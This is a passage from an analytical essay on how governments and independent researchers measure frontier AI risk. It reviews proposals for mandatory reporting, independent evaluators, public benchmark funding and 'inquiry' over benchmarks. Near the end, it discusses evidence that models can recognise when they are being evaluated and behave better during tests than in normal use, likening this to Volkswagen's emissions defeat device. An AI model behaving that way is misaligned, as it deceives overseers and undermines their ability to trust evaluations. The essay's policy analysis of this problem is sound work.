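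To prevent overreach, the framework includes an option to bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, which could seriously weaken government measurement. The agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant risk by the developer or an independent evaluator. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but if government scientists discovered a danger that everyone else had missed, the agency might be unable to act unless those scientists were also the official evaluator.

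Under Anthropic's framework, a public risk report should let readers reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to the one they would reach with all the company's information. Anthropic's August report arguably fell short of this standard on the speed of research.

### The case for mandatory reporting

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a different reason for legal duties. Governments may one day want to restrain AI development, and some developments could make this almost impossible. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Once such a model exists, nobody has a reliable way to verify that its developer has deleted every copy. Nobody knows in advance which abilities would make restraint almost impossible. Barnett therefore argues that governments should require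 companies to report capabilities early, and could also station inspectors inside them, as the United States does with nuclear power.

The point about copying is convincing, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. It is less clear that officials would recognise a warning, since Barnett concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that risk is hard to infer from a score. By his own reasoning, a report on a finished model may also come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. His argument therefore supports reports during development, including on how far AI has automated research, better than it supports a report at release.

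People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe can still accept a modest reporting duty. If officials never need the information, companies will have wasted some staff time. Without the duty, officials may be unable to get the information when they need it. This argument is weaker for resident inspectors, who would cost more and see more secrets.

Barnett also expects companies to lobby harder against restraint as they become richer. If he is right, governments will find it easier to pass reporting laws now than later. Anthropic's framework shows that not every company opposes such laws, though a company may support rules in general and still resist the ones that would burden it most.

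### The argument for independent researchers

1. Independent researchers sell no frontier model, so they gain little from a particular score.
2. They can publish what they find.
3. They have enough money and access to measure what matters.
4. Independent researchers should therefore do the measuring.

Evaluators that don't sell models may still have commercial interests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises what she sees as a loophole in the White House accord on independent assessments, but her firm sells AI assurance services. She discloses this, and her criticism may still be right. Beliefs can also bias a measurement. Curi notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. An evaluator who expects AI to be dangerous may look harder for evidence of danger. But researchers with different funders and beliefs can check each other's work.

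Researchers have the most freedom to publish when their evidence is widely available. Anyone can test a public model and publish the results, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on the company's internal records. Developers can also withdraw access later, and researchers who fear losing it can soften their conclusions.

Available funding limits how reliable a result can be. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex, because testing a group of agents introduces more sources of variation than testing one model.

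Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many runs. ARC Prize's tests of Astra cost about $358,000, so running them all four times would have cost more than $1.4 million. Developers and governments would also need four times as many runs, but they have much larger budgets.

### Who supplies research to American regulators

Researchers can also inform policy by commenting on proposed rules. American agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments before they make a rule final. Critics worry that AI companies could use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked at which groups supply the evidence.

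The study covered 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies, all of which led to some official response. The agencies had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates, supplementary files and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664.

The researchers used a language model to find the citations. In a test against passages people had marked by hand, about 80% of the citations it picked out were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the marked ones. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources.

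| Commenters | All sources cited, compared with businesses | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 1.1 times (no reliable difference) |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

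Businesses therefore didn't overwhelm regulators with research, at least through citations in public comments. But the study covered all kinds of businesses, not just AI developers. It counted only citations, so it would miss test results that a company described directly in its comment. It may also have classed a technical report on a company's website as a website rather than as research. The figures don't show that developers supplied less information about their models, or that any citation changed a regulator's mind.

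About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Officials who write rules for AI therefore have to judge a lot of evidence for themselves.

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 56% cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and nine universities. Businesses were unusual mainly because 64% of their citations to their own research were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

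The study classes civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who widen a policymaker's options, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data don't justify these labels, because the study didn't examine what the citations were for, and a group can cite fifty papers that all support the same policy. The study shows that universities and civil society bring regulators more published research, but not that they are neutral.

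### Publicly funded tests

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, want governments to pay for tests and independent institutes to run them. Their argument begins with how benchmarks wear out. They express the ability of a question to distinguish between leading models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, from 0 to 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is highest when θ equals c. A question that every leading model gets right, or every one gets wrong, can't tell them apart, and neither can one that has fully leaked. As models improve, only the hardest questions remain useful.

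They argue that these questions become disproportionately expensive because few people can write them. Their evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. People on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. This suggests that the relevant expertise is scarce, but it doesn't show that every good test needs it. Members of the public could play the games in ARC-AGI-3, yet leading models did badly on them at first. That benchmark also soon stopped being useful, so cheaper tests still need replacing.

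The argument for public funding is that the maker of a test receives only part of its value, because regulators, customers and other researchers also benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending I million dollars on a test produces total benefits worth 20√I million dollars. Society gains most if the maker spends $100 million, since beyond that each extra dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. A maker that captures only a quarter of the benefit would gain most by spending $6.25 million.

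Private companies can also influence which abilities a test covers, and they are more tempted to do so as scores matter more for sales and regulation. Public funding would reduce this problem, as Whittlestone and Clark recognised in 2021, but it doesn't guarantee good tests. Britain's AI Security Institute ran out of difficult hacking tasks although it was well funded. Esposito and Zhang want the law to protect public institutes from the companies they test, and the American centre's troubles suggest they also need protection from the government that funds them.

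Their proposal for secrecy is more useful. An institute would keep its current questions private but publish who runs it, who writes the questions, how it checks for leaks and when it retires a test. This would let outsiders judge the process without giving developers the answers. But secrecy also makes mistakes like those in FrontierMath harder to find, which their model leaves out. An institute could reduce this risk by letting outside experts check the questions in confidence and by publishing the questions after retiring them.

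### Inquiry instead of benchmarks

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, object that better tests don't solve the underlying problem. Once a measure becomes a target, people try to improve the score itself, as when schools teach to the test. Their example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They argue that the problem is worse with AI, because a model can learn to perform for tests without anyone telling it to.

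Gasser and colleagues exaggerate how directly evaluations change models when they claim that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is still going on. Testing a model doesn't normally change it. Developers change a model by training it on similar tasks, and they may also choose to release the version with the best score. Rules can apply to both decisions. But Gasser and colleagues also cite evidence that models can recognise when they are being evaluated. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't stop such a model from behaving better during a test than in normal use.

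They recommend that overseers keep checking that their tests measure what they are supposed to. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains that don't appear in the real world. They would use several measures instead of one combined score, and make benchmarks expire unless somebody shows that they still work. A new kind of body would mainly evaluate the evaluations. Social scientists and affected communities would take part, since technical experts alone can't decide what counts as harm.

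This would improve measurement rather than replace it, because overseers would still need data to spot most of the warning signs. The paper's own example of the Hubble telescope supports the same conclusion. The telescope's mirror had the wrong shape, and the error went unnoticed because the instruments used to check it were badly calibrated and nobody carried out an effective independent check. A separate measurement could have revealed the mistake before launch. The example is a good reason to avoid relying on one test or one tester, but not a reason to avoid testing.

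Expiry dates would also make long-term trends harder to follow, as the Census Bureau's wording changes did, unless evaluators ran the old and new tests side by side for a while.

Inquiry also needs evidence of what happens after release. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which NIST found that methods for monitoring AI systems in use lag well behind methods for testing them beforehand. Developers hold many of the records of use and incidents, so a body that evaluates the evaluations would need developers' cooperation or a legal right to see those records.
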